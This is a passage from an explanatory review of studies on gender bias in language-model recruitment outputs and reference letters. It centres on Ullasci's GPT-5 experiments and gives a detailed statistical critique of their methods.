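Ullasci also lists the adjectives that only one gender received. Eight went only to men: safety-conscious, ambitious, experienced, methodical, resourceful, dependable, insightful and resilient. Three went only to women: supportive, adaptable and inquisitive. Ullasci interprets the first list as describing competence and performance, and the second as describing support and flexibility.

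Lists of adjectives used for only one gender are weak evidence of a difference. An adjective that occurs only once will always be on such a list, and one that occurs twice has a 50% chance of being on it even if gender is irrelevant. Of the 11 words, only "safety-conscious" (five uses) and "supportive" (three) occurred more than twice.

### Describing the ideal candidate for a real job

For the second experiment, Ullasci took the 19 job titles from the first and searched LinkedIn for recent advertisements in Italy, three junior and three senior for each title, or 114 in total. In a new prompt, Ullasci told GPT-5 to act as an expert recruiter, gave it the full text of one advertisement, and asked for the ideal candidate's gender and three adjectives describing the candidate. Ullasci then asked for a portrait, with three adjectives each for posture, facial expression and clothing.

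The prompt allowed only "Female" or "Male" as the gender. GPT-5 chose a man 81 times (71%) and a woman 33 times (29%). If both had been equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 experiments.

Whether GPT-5 chose a man or a woman depended heavily on the job. All 12 of its ideal candidates for human resources jobs were women, and all 12 for operations, technical and manufacturing jobs were men. In consulting, it chose one woman and 17 men. Outside human resources, only 21 of the 102 ideal candidates were women.

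This result can be consistent with the first experiment, where gender had no clear effect on the suggested job. The two experiments measured different things, and a forced choice can exaggerate a mild association. If GPT-5 gave "Female" a probability of 70% for every human resources advertisement and always chose the more probable answer, it would choose a woman 12 times out of 12. The result therefore shows the direction of the association in these jobs, but not its strength.

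Ullasci and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 amplifies gender bias as well as reproducing it. But the July paper gives no baseline, such as the share of women among people in these jobs in Italy, to test whether the model exaggerates the inequality in the labour market. If men already held 71% of such jobs, the overall split would match the workforce. It would still be a poor way to describe an ideal candidate, because nothing in a job advertisement requires the person to be a man.

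#### Adjectives for the ideal candidates

The 33 women received 99 adjectives and the 81 men 243, so shares are more useful here than counts. Ullasci sorted these adjectives into eight new classes:

| Adjective class | Women (of 99) | Men (of 243) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis & Precision | 28 (28%) | 72 (30%) |
| Initiative & Drive | 10 (10%) | 39 (16%) |
| Adaptability & Flexibility | 6 (6%) | 14 (6%) |
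| Leadership & Authority | 10 (10%) | 34 (14%) |
| Reliability & Execution | 7 (7%) | 33 (14%) |
| Ambition & Achievement | 9 (9%) | 30 (12%) |
| Collaboration & Communication | 22 (22%) | 20 (8%) |
| Creativity & Style | 7 (7%) | 1 (0.4%) |

The pattern differs significantly by gender (chi-squared 30.37, 7 degrees of freedom, p = 0.00008). About four-fifths of the chi-squared total comes from the last two classes. Creativity & Style contributes the most, although it contains only eight adjectives, three of which are "elegant". Chi-squared tests are unreliable when expected counts are this small (about two for women), so the exact p-value isn't very reliable.

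The difference in Collaboration & Communication is better supported. The class as a whole understates it because more than half of the men's 20 words are "persuasive", which is more about influence than care. Without that word, the class makes up 19% of the women's adjectives and 4% of the men's. "Empathetic" described 5 of the 33 women and 2 of the 81 men. The rate for women was much lower than in the first experiment, but still higher than the rate for men.

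By contrast, Analysis & Precision made up almost the same share for both genders and contributed almost nothing to the chi-squared total. But the words GPT-5 used within that class differed by gender. It called 49 of the 81 men "analytical" (60%) but only 12 of the 33 women (36%), and it made up the difference by using "organized" and "precise" more often for women. "Strategic", which Ullasci put in the leadership class this time, described 19 men (23%) and 3 women (9%).

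This is the best support in the study for the claim that GPT-5 describes men as strategic and analytical, but the men and women in this experiment were not matched. GPT-5 chose women for every human resources job and men for nearly every consulting job, and an ideal strategy consultant will probably be described as "strategic" whatever their gender. The same problem affects "analytical". If GPT-5 never used the word for the 12 women in human resources, then it used it for 12 of the other 21 women, or 57%, almost the same as the figure for men. The thesis lists the adjectives by gender but not by job, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

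The jobs could also explain part of the difference in warmth, since more than a third of the women came from human resources. But the claim about warmth is better supported than the claim about analysis, because only the difference in warmth also appeared in the first experiment, where the backgrounds were matched.

GPT-5 used the more openly ambitious words almost equally for men and women. It called 22% of the men and 18% of the women "ambitious", and the figures for "proactive" are identical. The gap was larger for "reliable", which it used for 26% of the men and 6% of the women. Reliability is not usually part of the agentic stereotype of men, and the gap may again have more to do with the jobs, such as maintenance and production.

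#### The portraits

The portraits fit the result for warmth. Ullasci checked each one by eye and found that 26 of the 33 women were smiling (79%), compared with 22 of the 81 men (27%). GPT-5 described the faces of 36% of the women and 9% of the men as "friendly", and those of 14 men and no women as "serious". It described 88% of the men's faces and 39% of the women's as "focused". It also described 72% of the men and 36% of the women as standing or sitting in a "confident" way.

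An exception to the stereotype was "approachable", which GPT-5 used for the men's faces slightly more often than the women's (64% and 55%). As with the adjectives, differences between the portraits, such as a smiling recruiter and a serious maintenance technician, may reflect the candidates' jobs as much as their gender.

### What limits the results

Ullasci and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses. The sample is small and covers only Italian graduates under 35 and two genders. They used one model and one prompt for each experiment, so another model or a slightly different prompt might give other results. The advertisements came from one website in one country, and their wording may have influenced the gender that GPT-5 chose. Asking for exactly three adjectives makes the answers easy to count, but it may leave out much of what the model would write in a longer description.

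The July paper adds that some classes contain few observations, which makes the chi-squared tests less stable. It also warns about the repeated answers for each profile, which the March paper does not.

Another limit they mention, using ChatGPT with its default settings, may be more serious than it sounds. "GPT-5" on the ChatGPT website was several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. When a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions took over. The 72 answers in the first experiment may therefore have come from more than one model.

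That would only add noise if the switches affected women and men equally. But in the thesis, the women's profiles are numbered 1 to 12 and the men's 13 to 24. If Ullasci submitted them in that order, an update or a usage limit partway through could have affected mostly one gender and looked like gender bias. Ullasci and colleagues also note that ChatGPT may tailor its answers to a user's earlier prompts, which could cause a similar problem. Submitting the profiles in random order, each in a fresh conversation with no stored history, would have dealt with both problems. There is no particular reason to think such a switch produced 16 empathetic women and 3 empathetic men, but the design doesn't rule it out.

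Nobody can repeat the experiment under the same conditions. OpenAI (2026) scheduled GPT-5's withdrawal from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026, about a month before the first paper came out. *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives 23 July as the shutdown date for the chat version of GPT-5 available to programmers. Researchers can still reanalyse the original answers, because the dataset *2WFSS25-Gender-Bias-in-Generative-AI-assisted-Recruitment-Processes* (2026) contains every profile and response from the first experiment. They could compare each woman with the man who has the same background, or check whether "empathetic" still appears more often for women when GPT-5 suggested the same job to both.

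## How can a difference in wording be measured across prompts?

The first GPT-5 experiment compared women and men with the same background, which was the most important thing to get right. But it used only one model, one gender cue and one phrasing of the request. Its chi-squared test also treated 216 adjectives as independent observations, although they came from only 24 profiles.

### Building matched pairs

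Matching two prompts is easy when they are short lists of facts, because the researcher only has to swap "Female" for "Male". It is harder with real application materials, where gender can show up in many places.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They wrote eight versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and four racial groups, and changed the name, pronouns and titles such as "Ms." to match. They also removed details that could contradict the new identity, such as references to a husband or wife. They replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, since a degree from a women's college would contradict a male name.

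Then they checked that the swap had worked by asking the same models to report each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. The exceptions came from weaker models that refused to answer or wrote nonsense. Any test that uses names needs a check like this. "Andrea", for example, is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy. If a model doesn't connect the name with the intended gender, identical descriptions aren't evidence that it treats men and women alike.

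### Labels against names

Ullasci used an explicit label, which is hard to miss and adds nothing else to the prompt. But people asking for career advice rarely write "Gender: Female", and the label might also make a model more careful. Names are more realistic, but they also carry information about age, ethnicity and social class. If every woman in an experiment is named Kelly and every man is named Joseph, any difference in wording might have little to do with gender.

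Researchers usually use many names, so they can check whether a difference holds across the list or comes from one or two unusual names. For each group, Gaebler and colleagues chose 20 combinations of first name and surname from North Carolina's voter register, picking those that most strongly indicated race and gender.

The choice between labels, names and other cues can reverse a result. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's gender with an explicit label, a first name or an earlier conversation between a model and a real man or woman. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, the model favoured women with at least one cue and men with another, and the difference between the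 two cues was statistically significant.

Tonneau and colleagues then measured how often a researcher using only one cue would get the direction wrong, treating the direction given by most cues as correct. For gender, this happened 22.6% of the time. Names always gave the same direction as the majority, so they look like the safest single cue. But the researchers used three separate lists of names, which may have helped names form that majority.

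These models gave a yes, a no or a salary figure, so the percentages don't carry over directly to adjectives. Tonneau and colleagues mention other research that found the same dependence on cues in open-ended answers. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) tested models on moral dilemmas and found that most showed less bias when the prompt gave people names than when it labelled them. If GPT-5 behaves similarly, an experiment with names might find a smaller gap in the use of "empathetic" than Ullasci found with labels. It makes sense to run both versions and report the results separately, because an average could hide the difference between them.

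### Phrasings, models and classes

A result can also depend on how the researcher words the request. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-4 translate their prompt into a foreign language and back into English to get four versions with the same meaning but different words, such as "educator" for "teacher". The gender difference in scores changed only slightly. They checked only GPT-3.5 and only scores, so the result doesn't show that three-adjective descriptions are equally stable. For those descriptions, it would be worth varying the format too, for instance by asking for a short paragraph.

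Researchers should give the same prompts to several models, because developers train them differently and the adjectives one model uses may not be typical of others. Gaebler and colleagues tested eight models from three companies and found that the size of the gender difference varied.

The researcher should decide which words belong to which class, and which comparison matters most, before collecting any answers. Otherwise, they may choose whichever grouping gives the clearest result. For testing several classes, *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, offers Holm's procedure, which is slightly less strict than dividing the 5% threshold by the number of classes. With five classes, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, the next below 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125, and so on until one fails. The practical class in the GPT-5 experiment still narrowly fails, with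 a p-value of about 0.014.

### Planting a bias on purpose

A test that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of how three models judge résumés, reports that studies rarely confirm that their method can detect bias. The audit first confirmed that the models responded to real differences in candidate quality, then tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, loosening the prompt and adding language about "culture fit". Bias by race and gender stayed very small throughout, which is more convincing than a single test that found no bias.

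Someone studying adjectives can go further and plant a bias of known size:

1. Collect a large set of answers to prompts that give no gender, and label half of them "women" and half "men" at random. Any difference between the halves is then pure chance.
2. In one in ten of the "women's" answers, replace an adjective with "empathetic".
3. Give all the answers to coders who don't know about the change, and run the planned test on their results.
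4. Repeat this with many random labellings and count how often the test finds a significant difference.

If the test detects the planted bias only 30% of the time, finding no difference in the real answers is weak evidence that none exists. Planting "strategic" in the men's answers is also useful, because a coding scheme can catch one word and miss the other. The word list by Gaucher and colleagues, for example, would catch "empathetic" but not "strategic".

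Skipping step 2 gives a check for false alarms. With no planted bias, a test at the 5% level should report a difference about 5% of the time. If it reports one much more often, something is wrong with the statistics. This check can expose the problem described next only if all the repeated answers to a profile get the same random label.

### Nine adjectives from one profile

Ullasci submitted each profile three times and got three adjectives each time, for nine adjectives per profile. These nine are likely to be similar. If GPT-5 calls a 26-year-old with a technical background "practical" in the first answer, it will probably do so again in the second and third. The repeats add little new evidence about gender, but the chi-squared test treats each one as an independent observation.

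Statisticians call such a group of related observations a cluster, and they use a number called the design effect to correct for it:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × r

Here n is the number of observations in each cluster, and r is the correlation inside a cluster. An r of 0 means that two adjectives from the same profile are no more alike than two from different profiles with the same gender label, and an r of 1 means that all nine adjectives from a profile always belong to the same class. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, which deals with experiments on whole groups of people, shows that when r is 0.01, the uncertainty in a result goes up by about 4% with 10 observations per cluster but more than triples with 1,000. Running the same 24 profiles thousands of times would therefore make an uncorrected test more misleading.

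With nine adjectives per profile, the design effect is 1 + 8r. Dividing the chi-squared of 17.21 by it gives an approximate correction:

| Correlation r | Design effect | Corrected chi-squared | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.6 | 28.68 | 0.00001 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 17.21 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 1.4 | 12.29 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 9.56 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 6.62 | 0.16 |

The result stops being significant at the 5% level once r goes just above 0.1, which is not a strong correlation. At r = 0.2, the 216 adjectives contain about as much information as 83 independent ones.

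Nobody can calculate r from the published totals, and it could be negative. A model asked for three adjectives avoids repeating itself, so one relational word may make a second less likely in the same answer. It doesn't always avoid repeating a class, though, since the answer "Analytical, Empathetic, Curious" has two words from the Strategic & Rational class. But across the three answers for a profile, the correlation is probably positive.

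Nine adjectives form 36 possible pairs, 9 within the same answer and 27 across answers. If the correlation were −0.2 within an answer and 0.15 across answers, the average would be (9 × −0.2 + 27 × 0.15) / 36, or about 0.06, and the corrected p-value would be about 0.02. These correlations are invented to show how a negative correlation within answers could partly offset a positive one across answers.

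The correction may also be too strict, because it doesn't account for the matching. If a model describes technical profiles as "practical" whatever the candidate's gender, that raises r, but it also raises the count for women and men alike, so it doesn't create a gap between them.

### Averaging and pairing

Ullasci and colleagues kept all three answers for each profile to get a more stable picture of the model's behaviour. Repeating a prompt is useful for this, but the repeats should be combined before the statistical test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to statistics for language model evaluations, recommends averaging the answers to each question and treating the question as the unit of analysis. For the GPT-5 data, this means calculating one number per profile, such as the share of its nine adjectives that are relational.

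On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct margin of error was about three times the one from the usual formula, which ignores clusters.

Miller also recommends analysing the difference within each pair where possible. If a woman's profile and the matching man's profile both tend to attract practical adjectives, subtracting one score from the other removes that shared tendency. If the paired scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference compared with an unpaired analysis.

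Repeating a prompt averages out the randomness of individual answers, but it doesn't make the chosen profiles more representative. In a worked example with right-or-wrong answers, two runs reduce the variance by a third compared with one run, four runs reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. After a few runs, it's usually better to add new profiles.

Miller advises against turning off a model's randomness to get steadier answers. If "empathetic" has a 55% chance of appearing for women and a 45% chance for men, a model that always picks the more likely option will use it for every woman and no man. If the developer provides the probability of each word, researchers can read these probabilities directly and avoid the noise from random sampling.

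Even a test that accounts for clustering can be unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values in language models, puts the usual minimum at about 50. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. The GPT-5 experiment had 24 profiles, or 12 pairs.

### Shuffling the gender labels

A shuffling test needs neither a value for r nor a large number of clusters. It starts from the assumption that the gender label made no difference. If so, the nine adjectives for the woman in each pair could just as easily have gone to the man, and swapping them shouldn't matter. The test works like this:

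1. Match each woman with the man who has the same background, and calculate chi-squared from the real labels (17.21).
2. In some of the pairs, swap all nine of the woman's adjectives with all nine of the man's, and recalculate chi-squared.
3. Do this for every possible combination of swaps. Each of the 12 pairs can be swapped or left alone, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, including the original.
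4. The p-value is the share of combinations with a chi-squared of at least 17.21.

The comparison accounts for any similarity among a profile's adjectives because it keeps them together. The smallest possible p-value is 2 / 4,096, or about 0.0005, because swapping every pair always gives the same chi-squared as swapping none.

The same method works for a single word. GPT-5 used "empathetic" 16 times for women and 3 times for men, a gap of 13. If the woman got the word more often in all 12 pairs, only two of the 4,096 combinations would produce a gap that large in either direction, so p would be 0.0005. The totals would be the same if five women got the word in all three answers, a sixth woman got it once, and one man, matched with none of these six, got it three times, but p would then be about 0.13. The second pattern is less likely, but the published totals don't rule it out.

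The dataset *2WFSS25-Gender-Bias-in-Generative-AI-assisted-Recruitment-Processes* lists the answers profile by profile, so anyone can run the test on a computer in seconds. The test would show how much the repeated answers matter, but it wouldn't fix other problems with the design. Three of the pairs have a one-year age gap, and the model may have changed between the women's profiles and the men's.

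### When the job comes first

GPT-5 had to name a job before it chose the adjectives, so the job could have influenced its choice, whatever the candidate's gender. For example, suggesting a human resources post could have led it to choose "empathetic", and suggesting a factory maintenance job could have led it to choose "safety-conscious".

For women, the probability of "empathetic" is a sum over all the jobs that the model might suggest:

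P(empathetic | woman) = sum over jobs of P(job | woman) × P(empathetic | woman, job)

The gender label can make some jobs more likely, or it can make "empathetic" more likely for the same job. The adjective counts combine the two effects.

GPT-5 suggested human resources or user-experience research in 10 answers about women and 1 about men. If all 11 answers included "empathetic" purely because of the job, the word would still appear in 6 of the other 26 answers about women (23%) and 2 of the other 35 about men (6%). The gap would fall from 36 percentage points to 17. By this rough calculation, these jobs could explain at most about half of the gap, but the remainder is small enough that it could plausibly be chance.

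"Safety-conscious" is even weaker evidence. GPT-5 used it five times for men and never for women, but it also put men in maintenance eight times and women twice. If all five uses came from those ten answers and gender had no effect on the wording, there would be about a 22% chance that neither of the two answers about women contained the word.

The best way to separate the two effects is to name the job in the prompt. The researcher tells the model that a woman and a man with the same background are both applying for, say, a human resources post, and asks only for adjectives. Any difference in the adjectives can't come from the model suggesting different jobs. Repeating this with a range of jobs would show whether gender matters more in some of them. Running the original prompt on the same profiles would show how much the gap grows when the model also suggests the job.

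Simply asking for the adjectives first is less reliable, because some models, including one of the models called GPT-5, reason before they write the visible answer and may pick a job at that stage.

The existing data allow a partial check, which is to compare women and men who were given the same job title. By the job counts in Ullasci's appendix, 24 of the women's 36 answers and 30 of the men's have a job title that GPT-5 also suggested for the other gender. Matching these by title gives 21 pairs of one woman and one man, including 5 pairs of production supervisors and 3 of sales managers. The sample is small and the candidates in each pair might have different backgrounds, so this comparison could support a new experiment but not replace one.

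Whether the job effect counts as bias depends on the question being asked. It makes little difference to a woman who receives the answer whether "empathetic" came directly from her gender or through a job chosen because of her gender. But this distinction matters a great deal for the claim that GPT-5 describes equally qualified women and men differently for the same work.

### How large is the difference?

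A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data, so it should appear alongside a measure of size. For a table of counts, a common choice is Cramér's V:

V = √(chi-squared / (N × (k − 1)))

N is the total number of observations, and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. The GPT-5 table has two genders, so k − 1 = 1 and V is √(17.21 / 216), or 0.28. V would be 0 if the classes of adjectives appeared in the same proportions for both genders, and 1 if no class were used for both.

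The values for the other results of the first experiment are surprisingly close:

| Outcome | Observations | p-value | Cramér's V | Typical V if gender had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job class | 72 | 0.27 | 0.27 | about 0.24 |
| Industry class | 72 | 0.38 | 0.24 | about 0.24 |
| Adjective class | 216 | 0.002 | 0.28 | about 0.14 |

V is almost the same for jobs and adjectives, although Ullasci and colleagues report a gender effect only for adjectives. The p-values differ so much because there are three times as many adjectives as jobs. V also tends to be above zero in small samples even when gender has no effect, as the last column shows. V for jobs is close to the level expected by chance, while V for adjectives is about twice its chance level. If the adjectives from each profile are correlated, chance alone would produce a higher V, and the result for adjectives would exceed it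 by less.

Percentages are easier to interpret. GPT-5 used "empathetic" in 44% of answers about women and 8% of answers about men. Relational adjectives made up 25% of the adjectives used for women and 10% of those used for men. If all the adjectives were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this 15-point gap (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) would be about 5 to 25 points.

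For Strategic & Rational adjectives, the difference is 5 points in favour of women, with an interval from 7 points in favour of men to 16 in favour of women. The experiment therefore can't rule out a modest difference in favour of men, and detecting one would take much more data. "Analytical" appeared in 13 answers about women and 11 about men. If those counts reflected the true rates, a study would need about 1,100 independent answers for each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

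### What matched pairs can't show about real use

The results of even a well-designed audit can depend on the conditions the researcher chose. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), four models showed minimal bias in a simple hiring test. When the researchers added realistic details about the company, its location and its culture, all four became biased, by up to 11% in favour of interviewing Black candidates. That result concerns race and interview decisions, but a test based on a short list of labels could similarly fail to predict how a model describes people in a longer, more realistic prompt.

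The format of the task matters too. Rozado (2026) describes a study in which models favoured candidates with female names when they had to choose between two résumés, but rated women and men about equally when they saw one at a time. (Comparisons of two candidates also need a balanced order, since *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* cites evidence that ChatGPT prefers the first résumé.)

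Researchers also have to choose how to access the model. Many use a programming interface, which gives them more control over what they are testing. But Tonneau and colleagues point out that it may leave out instructions and filters that ordinary users encounter. Ullasci used the ChatGPT website, which is closer to real use but gives researchers less control.

A more basic limit of matched-pair tests is that real women and men don't submit identical applications. They may have different jobs, hobbies and ways of writing, and a model can respond to all of these. Gaebler and colleagues imagine a hiring system that deletes names and pronouns before scoring applications. A matched-pair test that changes only the name would correctly find no effect, but the system could still penalise women for details that tend to appear in their applications. When Gaebler and colleagues removed the obvious signs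 of gender from their real applications, models could still often infer it. A model might likewise describe women as warmer because of what their résumés contain, even if the name has no effect.

Finally, counting adjectives doesn't show how they affect readers. A recruiter might mark down an "empathetic" candidate, prefer her or not notice the word. Ullasci and colleagues suggest studying how people interpret and act on the descriptions, which would require an experiment with human readers.

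## Do reference letters and interview answers show the same split?

People ask models for whole letters or practice interview answers more often than for three adjectives. Researchers began testing such texts in 2023, two years before the GPT-5 experiment. The early models used more communal language about women, which fits the later finding that GPT-5 called women empathetic. Newer models show smaller differences or no detectable ones. Very few studies have tested whether models describe men as more analytical.

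### Letters written by ChatGPT in 2023

Wan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, which then ran ChatGPT, and Alpaca, a small model from Stanford University. Both are now obsolete. They first had ChatGPT write 120 letters from prompts that gave only a name and gender (Kelly, female, or Joseph, male), one of five ages and one of 12 occupations. For each class of words, they divided the odds of it appearing in Joseph's letters by the odds of it appearing in Kelly's, so a result of 1 means no difference.

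The ratio was 1.25 for masculine words, 1.18 for agentic ones, 0.91 for communal ones and 0.85 for feminine ones. It was 1.08 for ability words, a class that includes "analy*", "talent", "skill" and "creative". These figures are only a rough indication, because each gender had a single name.

In the main experiment, the researchers took paragraphs from Wikipedia biographies, replaced the names and switched the pronouns to produce 3,014 biographies of men and 3,014 of women. Each prompt included one of these biographies and asked the model to write a recommendation letter as a "prestigious" member of the person's occupation. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 letters and Alpaca wrote 4,228 usable ones. More than 60% of the biographies were about actors, comedians or writers, and analytical skill has little relevance to a comedian's recommendation letter.

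#### Typical words

The adjectives most typical of ChatGPT's letters for women included "warm", "emotional", "stunning" and "amazing". Those most typical of its letters for men included "respectful", "reputable" and "authentic", but also "humble", "generous" and "kind", which are hardly agentic. In Alpaca's letters, "responsible" and "organizational" were typical of letters for women, the reverse of part of the stereotype that Ullasci and colleagues later described in GPT-5. "Reliable" and "dependable" were typical of letters for men, as in the GPT-5 study.

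Neither "analytical" nor "strategic" was among the ten most typical adjectives for either gender. The closest words were "thinking", which was among the nouns most typical of men in ChatGPT's letters, and "thinker", which was among those in Alpaca's. This is weak evidence because ranking by odds ratio favours rare words.

#### Professionalism, excellence and agency

Wan and colleagues also classified every sentence by whether it was formal, whether it was positive, and whether it was agentic or communal. They treated formality as a sign of professionalism and positivity as a sign of excellence. Letters for men scored as more formal, more positive and more agentic in both models.

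Not all of these differences are convincing, because the researchers counted any p-value below 0.1 as significant. At the usual 5% level, the differences in formality in ChatGPT's letters and in positivity in Alpaca's were not significant (both p = 0.07). The difference in agency was highly significant for both models.

The difference was small, however. The researchers report a t-statistic of 10.47 for agency in ChatGPT's letters, and this can be converted into an approximate effect size:

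d ≈ t × √(2 / letters per gender) = 10.47 × √(2 / 3,014) ≈ 0.27

The letters for men were therefore about a quarter of a standard deviation more agentic, and the figure for Alpaca is almost the same. When Wan and Chang later scored letters from this experiment with their more accurate classifier, 57.5% of the sentences about men were agentic, compared with 55.2% of those about women. That is a difference of about a third of a sentence in a 15-sentence letter.

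#### Details the models invented

Models often add claims that the prompt doesn't support. Wan and colleagues used another model to check whether each sentence followed from the biography in the prompt, and counted those that didn't as invented. In one pair of letters, ChatGPT described a woman as having an "easygoing nature" and a man as having "natural talent".

The researchers' tests don't support their conclusion that the models amplify gender bias in the details they invent. They tested whether the invented sentences were less agentic than the whole letters for women, and more agentic for men. In ChatGPT's letters, the result for women was highly significant, but the p-value for men was 1.00. In a one-sided test, a p-value that close to 1 means there was a clear difference in the opposite direction, so the invented sentences about men were also less agentic than the whole letters.

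The invented sentences also differed from the whole letters in formality and positivity, in the same direction for women and men, and the same was true of Alpaca's letters. Perhaps many of the invented sentences were general praise, such as "I highly recommend her", which doesn't follow from a biography either. A better test would have compared the invented sentences about women with those about men.

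### Six prompts, and two directions for agency

One prompt can't show how stable a difference is. *What's in a Name?* (Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues, 2024) also tested GPT-3.5, but with six prompts and the 100 most popular American names for each gender. The researchers published their predictions before collecting 1,400 letters from the ChatGPT website. Three short prompts asked for letters for a research position, an early career award and a "kind colleague award", and the other three were longer versions of the same requests. Research assistants opened a new browser session for every letter so that one letter could not influence the next.

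The communal result was fairly stable across the six prompts. Letters for women contained significantly more communal words on three of them. On a fourth, the short request about a research position, they contained more of the words that writing guides recommend avoiding, such as "helpful" and "hardworking". Letters for men never contained significantly more communal words after a correction for the number of tests.

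Agentic words followed no such pattern. Women received fewer of them than men on the short versions of the two award prompts and more on the long versions. Neither research-position prompt produced a significant difference. The long career award prompt described an "outstanding biological scientist" and the long colleague award prompt described someone "hardworking and compassionate", but neither phrase obviously explains why the direction changed.

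The results also depended on the names used. Kaplan and colleagues ran the short career-award prompt another 200 times, 100 for "Mary" and 100 for "James". As expected, Mary's letters had more communal words than James's, but they also had more agentic words. In the earlier test of the same prompt, with 100 names for each gender, women's letters had fewer agentic words than men's. A researcher who tested only Mary and James would have drawn the wrong conclusion about women's names in general.

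One of the paper's examples fits the common summary almost perfectly. For the career award, ChatGPT praised Nicholas for "creativity and analytical rigor" and Abigail for her "positive attitude, humility, and willingness to help others". But the researchers chose this pair to illustrate a difference and didn't count how often the model called anyone analytical.

They did use LIWC's analytical thinking score, which measures writing style rather than the candidate's traits. Women's letters scored lower on both career-award prompts but higher on the long colleague-award prompt, so the score doesn't consistently favour men.

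LIWC's "clout" score, which is supposed to reflect status and confidence, was higher for women on five prompts. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT took a paternalistic tone when it wrote about women. A simpler possibility is that the clout result largely repeats the communal result. Social words raise the clout score, and letters for women contained more words for other people, such as "family" and "friend", on five prompts.

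### How many sentences change?

Wan and Chang measured the gap in biographies, student reviews of professors and reference letters. They tested a later version of GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each of their 5,400 prompts stated a name, race and gender. The prompts for biographies and letters also gave an age and an occupation, and those for reviews also gave a university department.

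The table shows how much higher their score, the percentage of agentic sentences minus the percentage of communal ones, was for men than for women:

| Text | Comparison texts | ChatGPT | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 10.1 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| Professor reviews | 1.9 | 6.6 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Reference letters | 4.6 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 |

Every sentence must be either agentic or communal, so replacing one kind with the other changes the score twice. The gap of 9.3 in ChatGPT's letters means that 57.9% of the sentences about men were agentic, compared with 53.3% of those about women. In a 20-sentence letter, about one sentence would be communal instead of agentic if the candidate were a woman. A reader comparing two letters would probably not notice the difference, though its direction was the same for every model and every kind of text.

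#### Are the models worse than people?

The gender gap in the human-written biographies used for comparison was larger than ChatGPT's or Llama 3's and slightly smaller than Mistral's. This only partly supports Wan and Chang's conclusion that language models show more gender bias than human writers.

Wan and Chang couldn't find a large public collection of human letters, so for comparison they used letters that Wan and colleagues had generated with a language model from biographies. The figure for those letters may be lower because the model had details of each person's career to write about, rather than only a name, an age and an occupation, and so relied less on stereotypes. The two sets of letters differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

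In the professor reviews, the models' gaps were several times larger than the students'. But students write about real professors, who differ in more than gender, and the students' gap, though small on average, varied widely between departments. Reviews of men scored 44 points higher than reviews of women in accounting and 21 points lower in fine arts. Some of these figures come from very few reviews (only 20 of the accounting reviews were about women), so much of the variation may be chance.

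#### Race and gender together

Each racial group had five men's names and five women's names, and the prompt also stated the person's race. The scores for reference letters were:

| Group | ChatGPT | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 19.8 | 9.1 | 25.8 |
| White women | 10.2 | −2.9 | 16.6 |
| Hispanic men | 15.3 | 8.7 | 21.1 |
| Hispanic women | 6.0 | −7.3 | 7.7 |
| Asian men | 14.9 | 7.9 | 21.5 |
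| Asian women | 5.2 | −3.0 | 13.9 |
| Black men | 13.5 | −0.8 | 13.0 |
| Black women | 4.7 | −5.3 | 5.5 |

White men had the highest score in all three models. In Llama 3's letters, the gap between White men and Black women was about 20 points, more than twice the average gender gap. Race could matter more than gender, since Llama 3 wrote more agentic letters for White women than for Black men.

Men scored higher than women of the same race in all 36 comparisons across the three kinds of text, and this consistency is stronger evidence than any single figure. Wan and Chang emphasise the low scores of Black women, who scored lowest in five of the nine combinations of model and kind of text. Hispanic women scored lowest in the other four, including all three for Mistral.

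These scores can't show whether the models described men as more analytical, because the classifier can count a sentence about a man's research as agentic, just like one about his ambition. They also can't show whether women received more warmth or only less praise for achievement.

### Interview answers

In an interview answer, the model writes as the candidate. Kong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude an applicant's name and one of 60 jobs, half male-dominated and half female-dominated. The models answered five common questions, such as "Tell me about yourself" and "Why should we hire you?". Names and pronouns indicated the applicant's gender.

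The answers differed in several ways:

- **Communal language.** Answers for women contained more words about emotions, social behaviour and other people.
- **Agentic language.** Answers for men contained more words about power, achievement and risk.
- **Analytical style.** Answers for men had a higher LIWC analytical thinking score. They were also longer and had longer sentences.

The analytical result adds little to the others, because answers for women contained more pronouns and adverbs, which lower the score automatically.

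Women scored higher in about two-thirds of the statistically significant differences, but the differences where men scored higher were larger relative to the average score. Most of these patterns held across the models and questions, including the question about weaknesses. It makes sense that they would hold there too, because three of the researchers read a sample of those answers and found that almost 98% turned the weakness into a strength, such as being a perfectionist.

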